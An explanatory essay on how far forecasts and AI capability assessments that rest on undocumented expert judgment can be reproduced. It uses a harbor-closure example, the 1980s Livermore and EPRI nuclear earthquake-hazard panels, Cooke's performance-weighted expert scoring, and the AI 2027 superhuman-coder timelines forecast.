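# Reproducibility of forecasts and capability assessments that rely on undocumented expert judgment

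## What it means to rebuild a result that contains human judgment

A result is reproducible when someone other than the original researcher can get it again. Scientists have valued this since the seventeenth century, when Robert Boyle argued that experimental facts are credible because others can produce them too. Today the word mostly refers to rerunning computations. One researcher publishes data and a program, another runs the program on the data, and the two compare outputs.

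A *judgment-dependent result* is a forecast or capability finding that would change if a different qualified person had made one of the choices behind it. For example, a forecaster may run a statistical model, think its answer is too low, and publish a higher one. A team testing an AI system may choose the tasks, decide how much help the system gets, and grade the answers by hand. Earthquake-hazard studies for nuclear plants contain such results, as do forecasts of AI progress and many *capability assessments*, which are findings about what an AI system can do, drawn from tests, expert ratings, surveys or a mix. Often nobody writes the choices down, so outsiders can't trace how the result was produced.

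Forecasters commonly combine calculation with judgment. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports that 55.6% of forecasts combined statistical and judgmental methods, and that adjusting a model's output is the most frequent form of judgmental forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke (2024) concluded that no central bank relies entirely on models and that judgment sometimes dominates. People have good reasons to adjust a model's output, since they hear things from businesses and colleagues that no model contains. But *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists bias, overreaction and undocumented interventions among the problems that earlier research had found in manual adjustment.

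### Two definitions and the gap between them

Scientific fields long used "reproducibility" and "replicability" loosely, and sometimes in opposite senses. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the "same input data; computational steps, methods, and code; and conditions of analysis". It defines replicability as getting consistent results across several studies of the same scientific question, each of which has collected its own data.

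Forecasting researchers make nearly the same distinction. In *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research*, Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues (2015) require a reproduction to yield the same numbers from the same methods and data, and a replication to yield the same qualitative conclusions from the same methods on different data. They call the use of different methods on the same data re-analysis.

In a reproduction, a number that a person chose is just another input. Anyone who enters it gets the published output, so the result passes even if the person picked the number on a whim. The National Academies ask researchers to record the data, the code, the software versions, the value of every setting, and the data's provenance, meaning who collected the data, when and how, and what happened to the data afterwards. That list includes the value of a parameter but not the reason someone chose it. They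 come closer in a later recommendation, where they ask researchers to describe their decisions to exclude data and, where they use statistical inference, their analytic decisions and when they made them. A forecast could follow all of these recommendations and still contain an unexplained adjustment.

Replicability does not describe expert judgment well either. If a second expert gives a different number from the same evidence, the comparison is not a replication in the National Academies committee's sense, because nobody has collected new data. If a second team uses both new data and new experts and gets a different answer, an outsider cannot tell which change caused the difference. Conclusions such as "this system poses low risk" fall outside the definitions of both reproducibility and replicability, because the committee uses "results" for the output of a study and excludes what people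 conclude from it.

Treating the judgments themselves as data can close much of the gap. *Expert elicitation* is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or estimates from experts and recording them. An outsider can then repeat the arithmetic that combined the answers, and another team can question a new panel. Someone has to record the judgments when the experts make them, because a year later the experts will remember them less reliably and will also know how things turned out.

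### Where judgment enters

Judgment can enter at seven points, and a single result may contain several of them.

- The question. Someone decides what exactly to forecast or test. In AI testing, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate the capability from the task that represents it. Legal reasoning is a capability; a set of multiple-choice questions about contracts is one possible task, and a different tester might have picked another.
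- The structure of the model. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) compares the forecasting program Prophet with several versions of ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models. Software selected one version, an analyst specified another by hand, and others allowed for seasons. The choice of version changes the forecast, so two competent analysts with the same data can publish different numbers.
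- The parameter values. Even with the structure fixed, someone may set a growth rate or a cut-off by hand because the data do not pin it down.
- The final adjustment. An *all-things-considered forecast* is a forecaster's final view after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, as Bernanke describes, came to believe that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly and for longer than the models implied, and they changed the published wage and inflation paths accordingly.
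- The help that testers give the system. *Elicitation of a model* means the prompting, tools and other help that testers use to bring out an AI system's best performance. (It shares only a word with expert elicitation.) A low score may mean that the system lacks the ability, or that nobody found the right prompt.
- The grading. Many tasks have no answer key, so a person or another AI system has to rate the output. The order in which a grader sees two answers can affect the rating, and Carro and colleagues warn that an AI grader may favor output from its own model family.
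- The verdict. Someone weighs a test score, a survey and a few anecdotes that point in different directions, and writes one sentence about what they add up to.

Judgments also accumulate from one forecast to the next. Bank of England staff usually start from the previous quarter's forecast and add new judgments to the old ones. They record these judgments each round, but Bernanke wanted a system that could track them over time and work out afterwards how much each had contributed to a forecasting miss. Some of the choices on the list are also so small that the people making them never think of them as choices, and Boylan and colleagues show how such choices can affect a result.

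Two teams tried to reproduce a prize-winning 2003 paper by Miller and Williams on seasonal forecasting. The paper was purely computational, its data were public, and Miller and Williams answered questions. The teams still had to guess how the two had calculated skewness, how they had started the smoothing procedure, and whether each forecast rolled forward as new data arrived. The teams' own results also differed at first, partly because one chose its smoothing method by the error on data it had held back and the other by the error on data it had already used. After several rounds of comparing notes, they could match each other exactly whenever they used the same smoothing parameters, but neither could match the original. One conclusion also changed, because a method that the 2003 paper had found better than the standard one did worse at longer horizons. Unstated choices caused these problems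 even in a purely computational paper, so a forecast that includes someone's unexplained judgment is much harder to reproduce.

### Four checks

The two standard definitions leave out judgment, so it helps to split the question of whether an outsider can rebuild a result into four checks. An invented example shows what each check requires.

A port authority wants the probability that storms will close its harbor for more than a week next year. Storms did so in 8 of the past 40 years, so a simple model gives 8/40, or 20%. A harbor engineer reviews this estimate and publishes 30%.

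In a *rerun*, an outsider repeats the calculation from the published inputs and gets the published output. Anyone with the storm record can reproduce the 20% figure, but reproducing the 30% figure also requires the engineer's ten points to be published. A rerun tests what the National Academies call reproducibility, with judgments counted among the inputs, and it is the easiest of the checks to pass.

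*Trace* means that each judgment can be followed to a person, a date, the evidence they saw and the reason they gave. The port's file might show that the engineer made the adjustment on March 3, after reading an inspection report, because the breakwater had begun to sink. An outsider could then challenge that reason. If the authority repaired the breakwater in April, for example, the ten-point adjustment should be removed.

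An outsider can *vary* a judgment by replacing it with another and seeing how far the result moves. Suppose that 5 of the 8 closures fell in the past 20 years. Using only those years raises the model's figure to 25% and the forecast to 35%. Removing the engineer's adjustment lowers the forecast to 20%. The adjustment therefore changes the forecast twice as much as the choice of period does, so a skeptic should focus on the breakwater. This check requires a working calculation with each judgment as a separate input, not just a written explanation.

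To *repeat* a result, a second set of qualified people makes the judgments afresh, and the two results are compared. Another engineer receives the same storm record and inspection report, without seeing the first answer, and settles on 22%. The eight-point gap is a first estimate of how much the forecast depends on whom the authority asked, though a rough one because two engineers are a very small sample. Repeat is usually the most expensive check, and unlike the others, it can fail without anyone having made a mistake. When a calculation does not rerun, somebody has made an error or left something out, but two careful experts can disagree without either having done anything wrong, and the size of their disagreement is then a useful finding.

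A result can pass some of the checks and fail others. If the port published its spreadsheet with "+10" typed into a cell, the result would pass Rerun and Vary but fail Trace. A long, thoughtful memo with no numbers would pass only Trace.

### What the published number leaves open

Suppose first that the port publishes both numbers, the model's 20% and the engineer's 30%. The size of the adjustment is then public and the reason is not. That may look like a small omission, but it matters as soon as anything changes. At least three rules turn 20% into 30%, and they part ways when new data push the model's figure up to 50%:

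| Rule the engineer may have used | Forecast when the model gives 20% | Forecast when the model gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten points | 30% | 60% |
| Multiply the odds by 12/7 | 30% | 63% |
| Average the model with a personal estimate of 40% | 30% | 45% |

Under the third rule, the forecast even falls below the model's. An outsider who knows only the two original numbers cannot tell which row applies, so they can repeat the old forecast but not update it.

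Now suppose the port publishes only the 30%. That number is the model's output plus the engineer's adjustment, and readers can't work out either part from the total. The model's output might have been 20%, with ten points added. It might have been 30%, which the engineer left alone, or 45%, which the engineer thought was far too high. Readers therefore can't tell whether the engineer trusted the model.

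Economists who study forecasts face this problem too. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, examined thousands of estimates of US growth that economists had sent to Bloomberg between 2000 and 2022. Each firm's model and each economist's judgment were private, so there was no way to separate them. Pedersen therefore assumed that every economist had started from the same baseline, the median of all the estimates, and counted any distance from the median as judgment. Pedersen acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. For instance, an economist whose model gave an estimate far from the median, and who adjusted it all the way back to the median, counts as having used no judgment. Two earlier researchers, McNees and Clements, avoided the problem by getting access to unpublished forecasting material, but readers without the same access still face it.

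### When nobody outside can run the system

AI testing can add a difficulty that even thorough notes on the judgment cannot remove when the test involves an *unreleased system*, which is a model, or an early version of one, that only its developer and invited parties can run. Outsiders cannot examine such a system, whereas in the port example the storm record was public and any engineer could inspect the breakwater.

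Carro and colleagues say a reader needs to know a tested system's name and version, whether someone has trained it further for a particular purpose, and the conditions of the test, such as the settings, the tools the system could use and the limit on its computation. These details let an outsider set up the same test on a public model, but not on an unreleased one, which the outsider cannot access. Developers also keep training their models, so a finding from March may concern a snapshot that the developer had replaced by May, when even the parties invited to test it could no longer go back to it.

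The nearest precedent is research on confidential records. The National Academies note that some national statistics offices let approved researchers in to check each other's work. The Academies also describe databases that grow constantly, so the same query returns different data a year later. Exact reproduction is then impossible, though anyone with access can still attempt a replication on the newer data. Results about unreleased AI systems are harder to replicate, because even a replication with new test questions requires access to the system.

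An outsider without access to the model can still do parts of the four checks. If the developer publishes the scores, an outsider can rerun the statistics. The trace check depends on whether the developer gives its reasons, and on *redaction*, the removal of non-public information from a report before publication. An outsider can vary the judgments made after the test, such as how much weight to give a survey, but not the prompts or the tools. The repeat check is limited to regrading saved answers, if the developer shares them. Reporting templates can improve the written record, but they do not give outsiders access to the model.

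### Reproducible is not the same as accurate

None of the four checks shows whether a result is true. The National Academies give the example of a program that contains an error, where a second researcher who runs the same program gets the same wrong answer. They also compare reproducibility to archery. Three arrows can land close together in the outer ring, so someone who cannot see the bull's-eye should not take a tight grouping as evidence of good aim. A forecasting tool that every analyst uses with the same default settings will produce this kind of agreement. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* argues that people should weigh reproducibility alongside accuracy when they choose a method. There is reason for caution here, because the two should be judged separately and high reproducibility should not raise a method's rating for accuracy.

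Conversely, the 30% forecast for the harbor may be excellent even if the engineer wrote nothing down about it. Evidence on real adjustments is too mixed to justify either trusting or distrusting them as a general rule. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews several field studies. Experienced warehouse planners beat a statistical forecast on highly variable products and only matched it on stable ones. At a British pharmaceutical company, large downward adjustments helped, while upward ones, especially small ones, made forecasts worse on average. In Pedersen's data, judgment improved accuracy for fewer than a third of the economists. A failed reproduction also doesn't show that the original was false. The National Academies cite an attempt by Chang and Li to reproduce 67 economics papers, which succeeded for half of them, and some of the other half may well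 be correct.

Even if accuracy is what counts, the record matters because it lets people find errors. In another of the Academies' examples, an economist trying to reproduce earlier work found faults in a statistics program that many researchers in the field were using. The stronger reason is that accuracy often cannot be measured when people need it. A weather forecaster with thousands of past forecasts can earn trust without explaining any of them, since anyone can compare the forecasts with the weather. The harbor forecast gets one outcome a year. If the port stays open, 20% will look slightly better than 30%, and if it closes, 30% will look better, but neither outcome is much evidence of which engineer to believe. For an earthquake that strikes a given site once in ten thousand years on average, nobody alive will be able to score the forecast, so people can only check how the experts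 arrived at it.

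## Nuclear earthquake-hazard studies: two expert panels and two answers

Reactor engineers faced this problem early because serious accidents were too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a US government study that reported an estimate in 1975. His team broke an accident into a chain of smaller failures, such as a pump not starting, and combined their probabilities. Where there were few failure records, the team asked experts for estimates and documented every step of the questioning so that other scientists could review it. The documents showed that experts often gave widely different estimates of the same quantity. It remained unclear how to combine such estimates or tell whether any of them were reliable.

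Large earthquakes are so uncommon in the eastern United States that geologists do not fully understand where or why they start, yet dozens of nuclear plants stand there. Lawrence Livermore Laboratory's *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1980), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tabulates in detail how ten experts answered a questionnaire about eastern earthquakes and the shaking they cause. A later volume of the same project, *Seismic hazard analysis application of methodology, results, and sensitivity studies*, gives as its most important conclusion that expert opinion was a viable supplement to the sparse data, a conclusion that a second panel soon put to a harder test.

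### The same plants, studied twice

A seismic hazard estimate gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed some strength. To calculate it, analysts need input from two kinds of experts. Source experts map the areas where earthquakes can start and estimate how often each area produces earthquakes of each magnitude. Ground-motion experts estimate how hard an earthquake of a given magnitude shakes the ground at a given distance.

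Suppose, with invented numbers, that one area produces a magnitude 6 earthquake once in 1,000 years, and that such an earthquake has a 2% chance of shaking the plant harder than its designers allowed for. The yearly probability is then 1/1,000 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000. A real calculation adds up such products over every area, magnitude and distance. Because the inputs are multiplied, a ground-motion expert who says 20% instead of 2% raises the answer tenfold.

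In the 1980s two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Livermore covered 69 sites for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electric utilities' research body, covered most of the same ones. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) gives the fullest comparison of their methods. Both groups used formal expert elicitation for the earthquake sources, but Livermore questioned its experts individually, while EPRI questioned teams of geoscientists.

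The Livermore and EPRI studies differed more on ground motion. Livermore asked each member of a panel to assign weights to a set of ground-motion models, and kept discussion to a minimum to avoid influencing their choices. For the EPRI study, a few people at one consulting company gathered information in workshops, then chose three models and set the weights themselves.

Each group produced many hazard curves for each plant, one for each combination of expert opinions, and summarized them by their mean and median. Budnitz and colleagues report that the two groups' means differed significantly at most sites. The medians were much closer, generally within a factor of two, with the largest gaps at plants built on soil. The difference in means caused years of concern because the results mattered for policy in several areas.

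### How one expert can move a mean

Much of the attention fell on one member of Livermore's ground-motion panel, known in the literature as Expert 5. *Seismic Working Group Meeting Of March 11 1991*, a US Department of Energy document on how to use the two studies, reports that Livermore had recognized in 1987 that this expert's input could dominate the upper end of the results, particularly at plants built on rock. Two reviewers, McCann and McGuire, doubted the assumptions Expert 5's model used to predict eastern shaking from western earthquake data.

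In an invented panel, four experts put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1, 2, 2 and 3 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 100 in 100,000. The fifth estimate raises the mean from 2 to 21.6 in 100,000 but leaves the median at 2. A reader who sees only the mean would conclude that the panel considers damaging shaking about ten times as likely as four of its five members do on average.

By contrast, the EPRI study may have understated the uncertainty about ground motion, according to the same Energy Department document. This makes the top and bottom of its range less trustworthy and could make its mean unreliable too, so discarding Livermore's mean and keeping EPRI's would not settle the matter.

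Regulators could avoid much of the trouble by using medians, which hardly move when one expert gives an extreme answer. But if Expert 5 happened to be right, a regulator relying on the median would never notice. According to NRC's *Issue 199*, the agency set its reference probability, the yearly chance of shaking beyond a plant's design earthquake, at a median of 1 in 100,000, based on 29 eastern plants. Preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 suggested that the median for those plants had risen to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because scientists had developed new ground-motion models. That increase is larger than the usual gap between the two panels' medians.

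### The committee's explanation

Several groups tried to find out why the means differed. *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States*, a 289-page report by Bernreuter, Mensing and Savy for Livermore, compares the two studies. In the early 1990s Livermore also consulted its ground-motion experts again. After a one-day workshop, it interviewed them individually, this time asking for shaking estimates at chosen magnitudes and distances. According to *Comparison of the PSHA results of the 1993-EUS- update and the 1998-TIP*, a later Livermore comparison, the revised results still differed substantially from EPRI's.

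The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then jointly funded a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. It began work in 1993 and published its report (Budnitz et al.) in 1997. According to the abstract, the report's most important conclusion is that differences between hazard studies come from procedure rather than earth science.

The committee is more cautious in the body of the report, where it calls differences in both the inputs and the procedures "among the key reasons" for the gap and says that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. Its members chose not to search the two studies for specific errors, because they thought an improved method would be more useful than deciding which study was correct. The procedural explanation is therefore itself an expert judgment, made by people who knew both studies well and had talked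 to their leaders. It is plausible, but nobody isolated the effect of procedure by giving the same experts two different procedures.

The committee complained that the experts had not met enough to clear up simple misunderstandings, and that analysts had not always shown them what their answers implied. For example, an expert might estimate two linked numbers that describe how often earthquakes of each size occur, without seeing that together they implied an odd rate of large ones. The committee also said that responsibility for the combined answer was spread so widely that some experts felt no connection to it.

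It mainly criticized deciding in advance to weight every expert equally. Budnitz and colleagues accept equal weights when the experts are equally credible, draw equally on the same evidence, and fairly represent the wider field. An expert who gives weight only to his or her own model breaks the last condition. Suppose one member of a five-person panel does this, and nobody else in the field shares that member's view. Adding four more experts, each agreeing with a different one of the other four members, would make the panel more representative. The lone view would then deserve 1/9 of the weight instead of 1/5, and each of the other four views would deserve 2/9.

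The correction lowers the mean of the invented panel above from 21.6 to about 12.9, which is still more than six times the median. Reweighting on these grounds alone would not have stopped an outlier from distorting the mean. The committee expected discussion to help more, because an expert with a weak argument might revise it. If discussion failed, the committee allowed the person combining the panel's answers to reduce the outlier's weight.

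Because experts rarely agree on one model, the committee also changed the panel's task, asking experts to describe the range of views that informed scientists hold and how much weight each view deserves. In the committee's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could use only one, but they gave very similar weights to the full set of models. This result is encouraging, although the committee ran the workshops itself and nobody had yet used its full procedure in a real study. A National Research Council panel reviewed the report and took its main message to be that choosing experts carefully and leading their discussions skillfully improves a study.

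### Four levels of study and two tiers of records

A full expert panel is expensive, so the committee defined four levels of study. The project leader can choose a different level for each question, and an integrator is responsible for summarizing the range of scientific views on that question. In the committee's example, the leader of a study for a suspension bridge in Illinois might choose Level 3 for the disputed evidence of large prehistoric earthquakes and Level 1 for everything else.

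| Level | What happens | Who weighs the competing views | What there is to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reads the literature | The integrator | Sources used, weights chosen and the reasons |
| 2 | The integrator also talks to scientists who hold the competing views | The integrator | Also what those scientists argued |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate | The integrator | Also the debates and how they affected the weights |
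| 4 | A facilitator leads a formal panel through workshops and interviews | Each panel member, then the facilitator | Also each member's estimates and reasons, and the facilitator's reasons for the combined result |

The last column follows from the work done at each level. The committee wrote one set of documentation rules for studies of all sizes, although it let the details vary with a study's purpose. At every level, a named person must take responsibility for the result, and outside reviewers must check the work. The committee recommended that reviewers of complex studies take part from the start, when their advice can still change the procedure, and admitted that this makes them somewhat less independent.

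Budnitz and colleagues divide the records into two tiers. The first tier, which goes into the published report or its appendices, must contain the participants' names and roles, the equations, the data available to the experts, what the analysts asked them and how, and the method of combining the answers. It must also show how much each earthquake source contributes to the result and how the result changes when an important input changes. For example, if experts propose three values for the largest possible earthquake in an area, the analysts can run the calculation with each and print the three curves.

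The second tier holds most of the material, including calculation files, software descriptions, data catalogs and the detailed results in computer-readable form. The study team keeps it in "an appropriately accessible, usable, and (if appropriate) auditable form". This is a weakness for outsiders, whose access depends on what the team considers appropriate. Still, the committee treated documentation as no less important than technical competence, partly because a later team can update a study only if it knows how the first team reached its numbers.

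### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

SSHAC would give less weight to an expert whose view does not represent the field, even if that expert is right. Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, proposed testing the experts instead. His method, the *classical model*, dates from the late 1980s.

1. The analyst writes a set of questions from the experts' own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. The experts do not know them.
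2. For each question, every expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third.
3. These values create four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts where the true answers fell and turns the counts into shares, s.
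4. The analyst computes an accuracy score from the mismatch between s and p.
5. The analyst computes an information score, which is higher for an expert who gives narrower ranges.
6. The expert's weight is accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst scales the weights to add up to one and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that actually matter.

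The accuracy score is

accuracy = 1 − F(2N · I(s,p)), where I(s,p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

N is the number of questions, and F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for judging whether counts fit a prediction. I(s,p) is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, though the chi-square curve is only an approximation when there are few questions.

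Suppose two experts each answer N = 10 questions. If the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the first expert's four ranges, then s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and I(s,p) is about 0.044. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 0.89, and the accuracy score is about 0.83. If they fall 4, 1, 1 and 4 across the second expert's ranges, then I(s,p) is about 1.36, the product is 27.3, and the score is about 0.000005. The second expert was surprised eight times out of ten, but the stated ranges allow for one surprise in ten.

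Scoring accuracy alone would favor experts who give vague answers. An expert whose ranges are so wide that the truth never falls outside them, with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0, still scores 0.55 for accuracy. The information score corrects for this. It uses the same function but compares p with w, the share of the whole scale that each of the expert's ranges covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 has w = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), and I(p,w) is about 1.15. An expert who answers 25, 50 and 75 scores about 0.37.

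Here are three invented experts, with a cut-off of 0.05 and, for simplicity, the same information score on every question:

| Expert | Typical answer | Where ten truths fell | Accuracy | Information | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.15 | 0 |
| B | 25, 50, 75 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 85% |
| C | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 15% |

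Expert A gives the most precise answers but gets zero weight. Accuracy usually decides the weights, because it can vary by a factor of many thousands while information varies far less. The cut-off also matters a great deal, since raising it to 0.15 would exclude Expert C and make the panel's forecast Expert B's alone. In the full method, the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Over many questions, experts maximize their expected score only by stating what they really believe.

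### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Analysts have applied the method widely, from volcano monitoring on Montserrat to the World Health Organization's estimates of foodborne disease. In 33 professional studies conducted after 2006, 227 of 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the 33 panels included at least one expert with an acceptable score. Other ways of identifying accurate experts seem to work poorly. In a few studies, experts ranked one another, and those ranked higher tended to perform worse. Weights based on citation counts did about as well as equal weights.

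Performance weights gave the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, equal weights in 3, and direct averaging of the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% values in 4. This comparison is biased toward performance weighting, because the analysts scored it on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

A fairer test would score forecasts of the quantities that the panel met to estimate, but their true values rarely become known in time. Researchers therefore use some of the test questions to set the weights, score the combined forecast on the rest, and repeat this for other splits. Ten questions can be split in 1,022 ways, or 45 if eight are always used to set the weights. When researchers tried every split, performance weights still beat equal weights overall, and by more when more questions were used to set them. The accuracy score for performance weights was lower than in the original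 test, though, so part of their apparent advantage came from fitting them to the questions.

The analyst also needs enough questions to tell good experts from bad when setting the weights, and enough left over to tell the weighting schemes apart when scoring them. Using 80% of the questions to set the weights is a compromise, and with ten questions it leaves two for scoring.

McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) reviewed the field in *Aggregating predictions from experts*. They found no consensus on the best way to combine forecasts and described the gains of advanced methods over equal weights as marginal. The work they cite for the marginal gains dates from 1971 to 1999 and covers many kinds of weighting, so it does not directly contradict the 33 later studies. However, users of the classical model produced nearly all the data that support it. The evidence moderately favors performance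 weights when an analyst has enough good test questions.

Good test questions for earthquake-hazard experts are hard to write. Analysts can test experts on the shaking from small and moderate earthquakes, which instruments record often, but the panel must judge large eastern earthquakes that nobody has recorded at close range. Nobody can check directly whether skill with moderate earthquakes carries over to extreme ones. It may not, because an early study of the method found that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores in their own field.

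The accuracy score also depends on the number of questions. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 over twenty questions has the same shares as one with 1, 4, 4 and 1 over ten, but the first scores 0.62 and the second 0.83. Scores are therefore comparable only between experts who answered the same number of questions.

### What outsiders could check

The hazard studies did well on Trace. Their records connected an alarming mean to the upper end of the range, that end to one expert, and that expert to a model that relied on western data. McCann and McGuire could then dispute the model. A study can do well on Trace without publishing who gave each estimate, however. In the classical model, analysts publish the experts' names and reasoning, but only reviewers approved by the study's sponsor can see which expert gave which numbers, so that experts will answer candidly.

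Because Livermore had kept each expert's input separate, analysts could rerun the calculation and vary its inputs, using four ground-motion experts instead of five, and compare the results. If the laboratory had asked the panel to agree on a single model, nobody could have removed Expert 5's input afterwards, and the model would have hidden the disagreement without resolving it.

Most forecasts are never repeated, but this hazard assessment was, because two sponsors each paid for a study. EPRI's study differed from the other in its experts, how it questioned them and how it chose ground-motion models, so we cannot tell from the gap between the two means how much came from the choice of experts.

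From 2008 to 2011, a joint project backed by the NRC, the Energy Department and EPRI built a new model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, replacing the source models from the 1980s. It was a SSHAC Level 3 study, according to PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*. Occupational Health & Safety's *Seismic Study to Aid Some Nuclear Plants' Hazard Reviews* (2012) reported that calculations with the new model would probably show a higher likelihood of a given level of shaking than earlier ones had. Having one source model instead of two made regulation simpler for plant operators, but it also removed the comparison that had revealed the original disagreement. Reviewers can judge whether a joint team considered the full range of scientific views, but they need a second team's results to see how much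 two careful groups would differ.

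## The AI 2027 timelines forecast: public code and unexplained adjustments

Like the earthquake panels, forecasters of advanced AI must estimate the date of something that nobody has seen happen. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. A technical appendix, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supported the date by estimating when a leading company would first build a *superhuman coder*. Lifland and Jurkovic also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, to make its own estimates.

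A company has a superhuman coder when it can spend 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The forecasters used two simulations, and then each gave an all-things-considered forecast. Their median dates were:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon simulation | Benchmarks-and-gaps simulation | All-things-considered |
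|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

Anyone could download the roughly 300 lines of simulation code and read the reasons for most of the inputs, but the last column had no code and almost no explanation.

### Counting doublings

The time-horizon simulation extends a trend that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had recently published. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, here 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR had found that time horizons double every few months. To extend the trend, a forecaster has to choose a starting horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the time per doubling.

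Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Anthropic's newest model. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months after weighing METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024 against 2.5 months on another coding benchmark. Jurkovic set the required horizon at 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland set it at 10 years. Lifland thought about six months would be enough on a company's real work, but he set a much higher bar for METR's tasks, partly because METR had not timed the very best engineers on them.

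The forecast uses a working year of 2,000 hours, or about 167 hours a month. Jurkovic's threshold is then about 250 hours, which is 1,000 times the starting horizon and takes about 10 doublings to reach. Lifland's is 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the starting horizon and takes about 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes 45 months and reaching Lifland's takes 73.

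Jurkovic also gave a 40% probability, and Lifland 45%, to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, so n of them take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. That comes to 29 months for Jurkovic and 37 for Lifland. The total stays below 45 months however high the threshold, because 0.9ⁿ is always above zero.

The 10% matters more than it seems to, as the same arithmetic with other values shows:

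| Change in each successive doubling time | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold | Longest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 | no limit |
| No change | 45 | 73 | no limit |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time, this puts their forecasts more than two years apart. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap falls to eight months, so the choice they disagreed about most has little effect.

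Besides counting doublings, the simulation added about 4 months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than they have released. It also assumed that AI systems would speed up AI research along the way, which had a large effect. Without that speedup, Lifland's numbers lead to mid-2028 on the faster curve and mid-2031 at a constant doubling time. When the authors later ran the full simulation with every input at its median, they got January 2027 and September 2028.

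### Seven gaps and three sets of guesses

Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation. It starts from the date when AI systems reach the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering tasks. From there the forecasters estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, would close each remaining gap between that test and the real job. Their median estimates were:

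| Gap to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

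The sums are only a rough guide, because medians don't generally add up to the median of the total. The disagreement comes from the gaps that depended mostly on judgment. FutureSearch expected a longer delay than the others for each of these, but the shortest delay for longer tasks, the one gap that the forecasters could calculate from METR's trend.

This comes close to the Repeat check, which few forecasts get. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, explained why FutureSearch expected a later date and listed its overall median of 2033 beside Jurkovic's 2028 and Lifland's 2030. But all three used the same list of gaps, so comparing their forecasts doesn't show how much the answer depends on the list. The estimates also weren't all separate judgments. For large codebases, Jurkovic gave the same figure and range as Lifland and wrote that his reasoning was the same.

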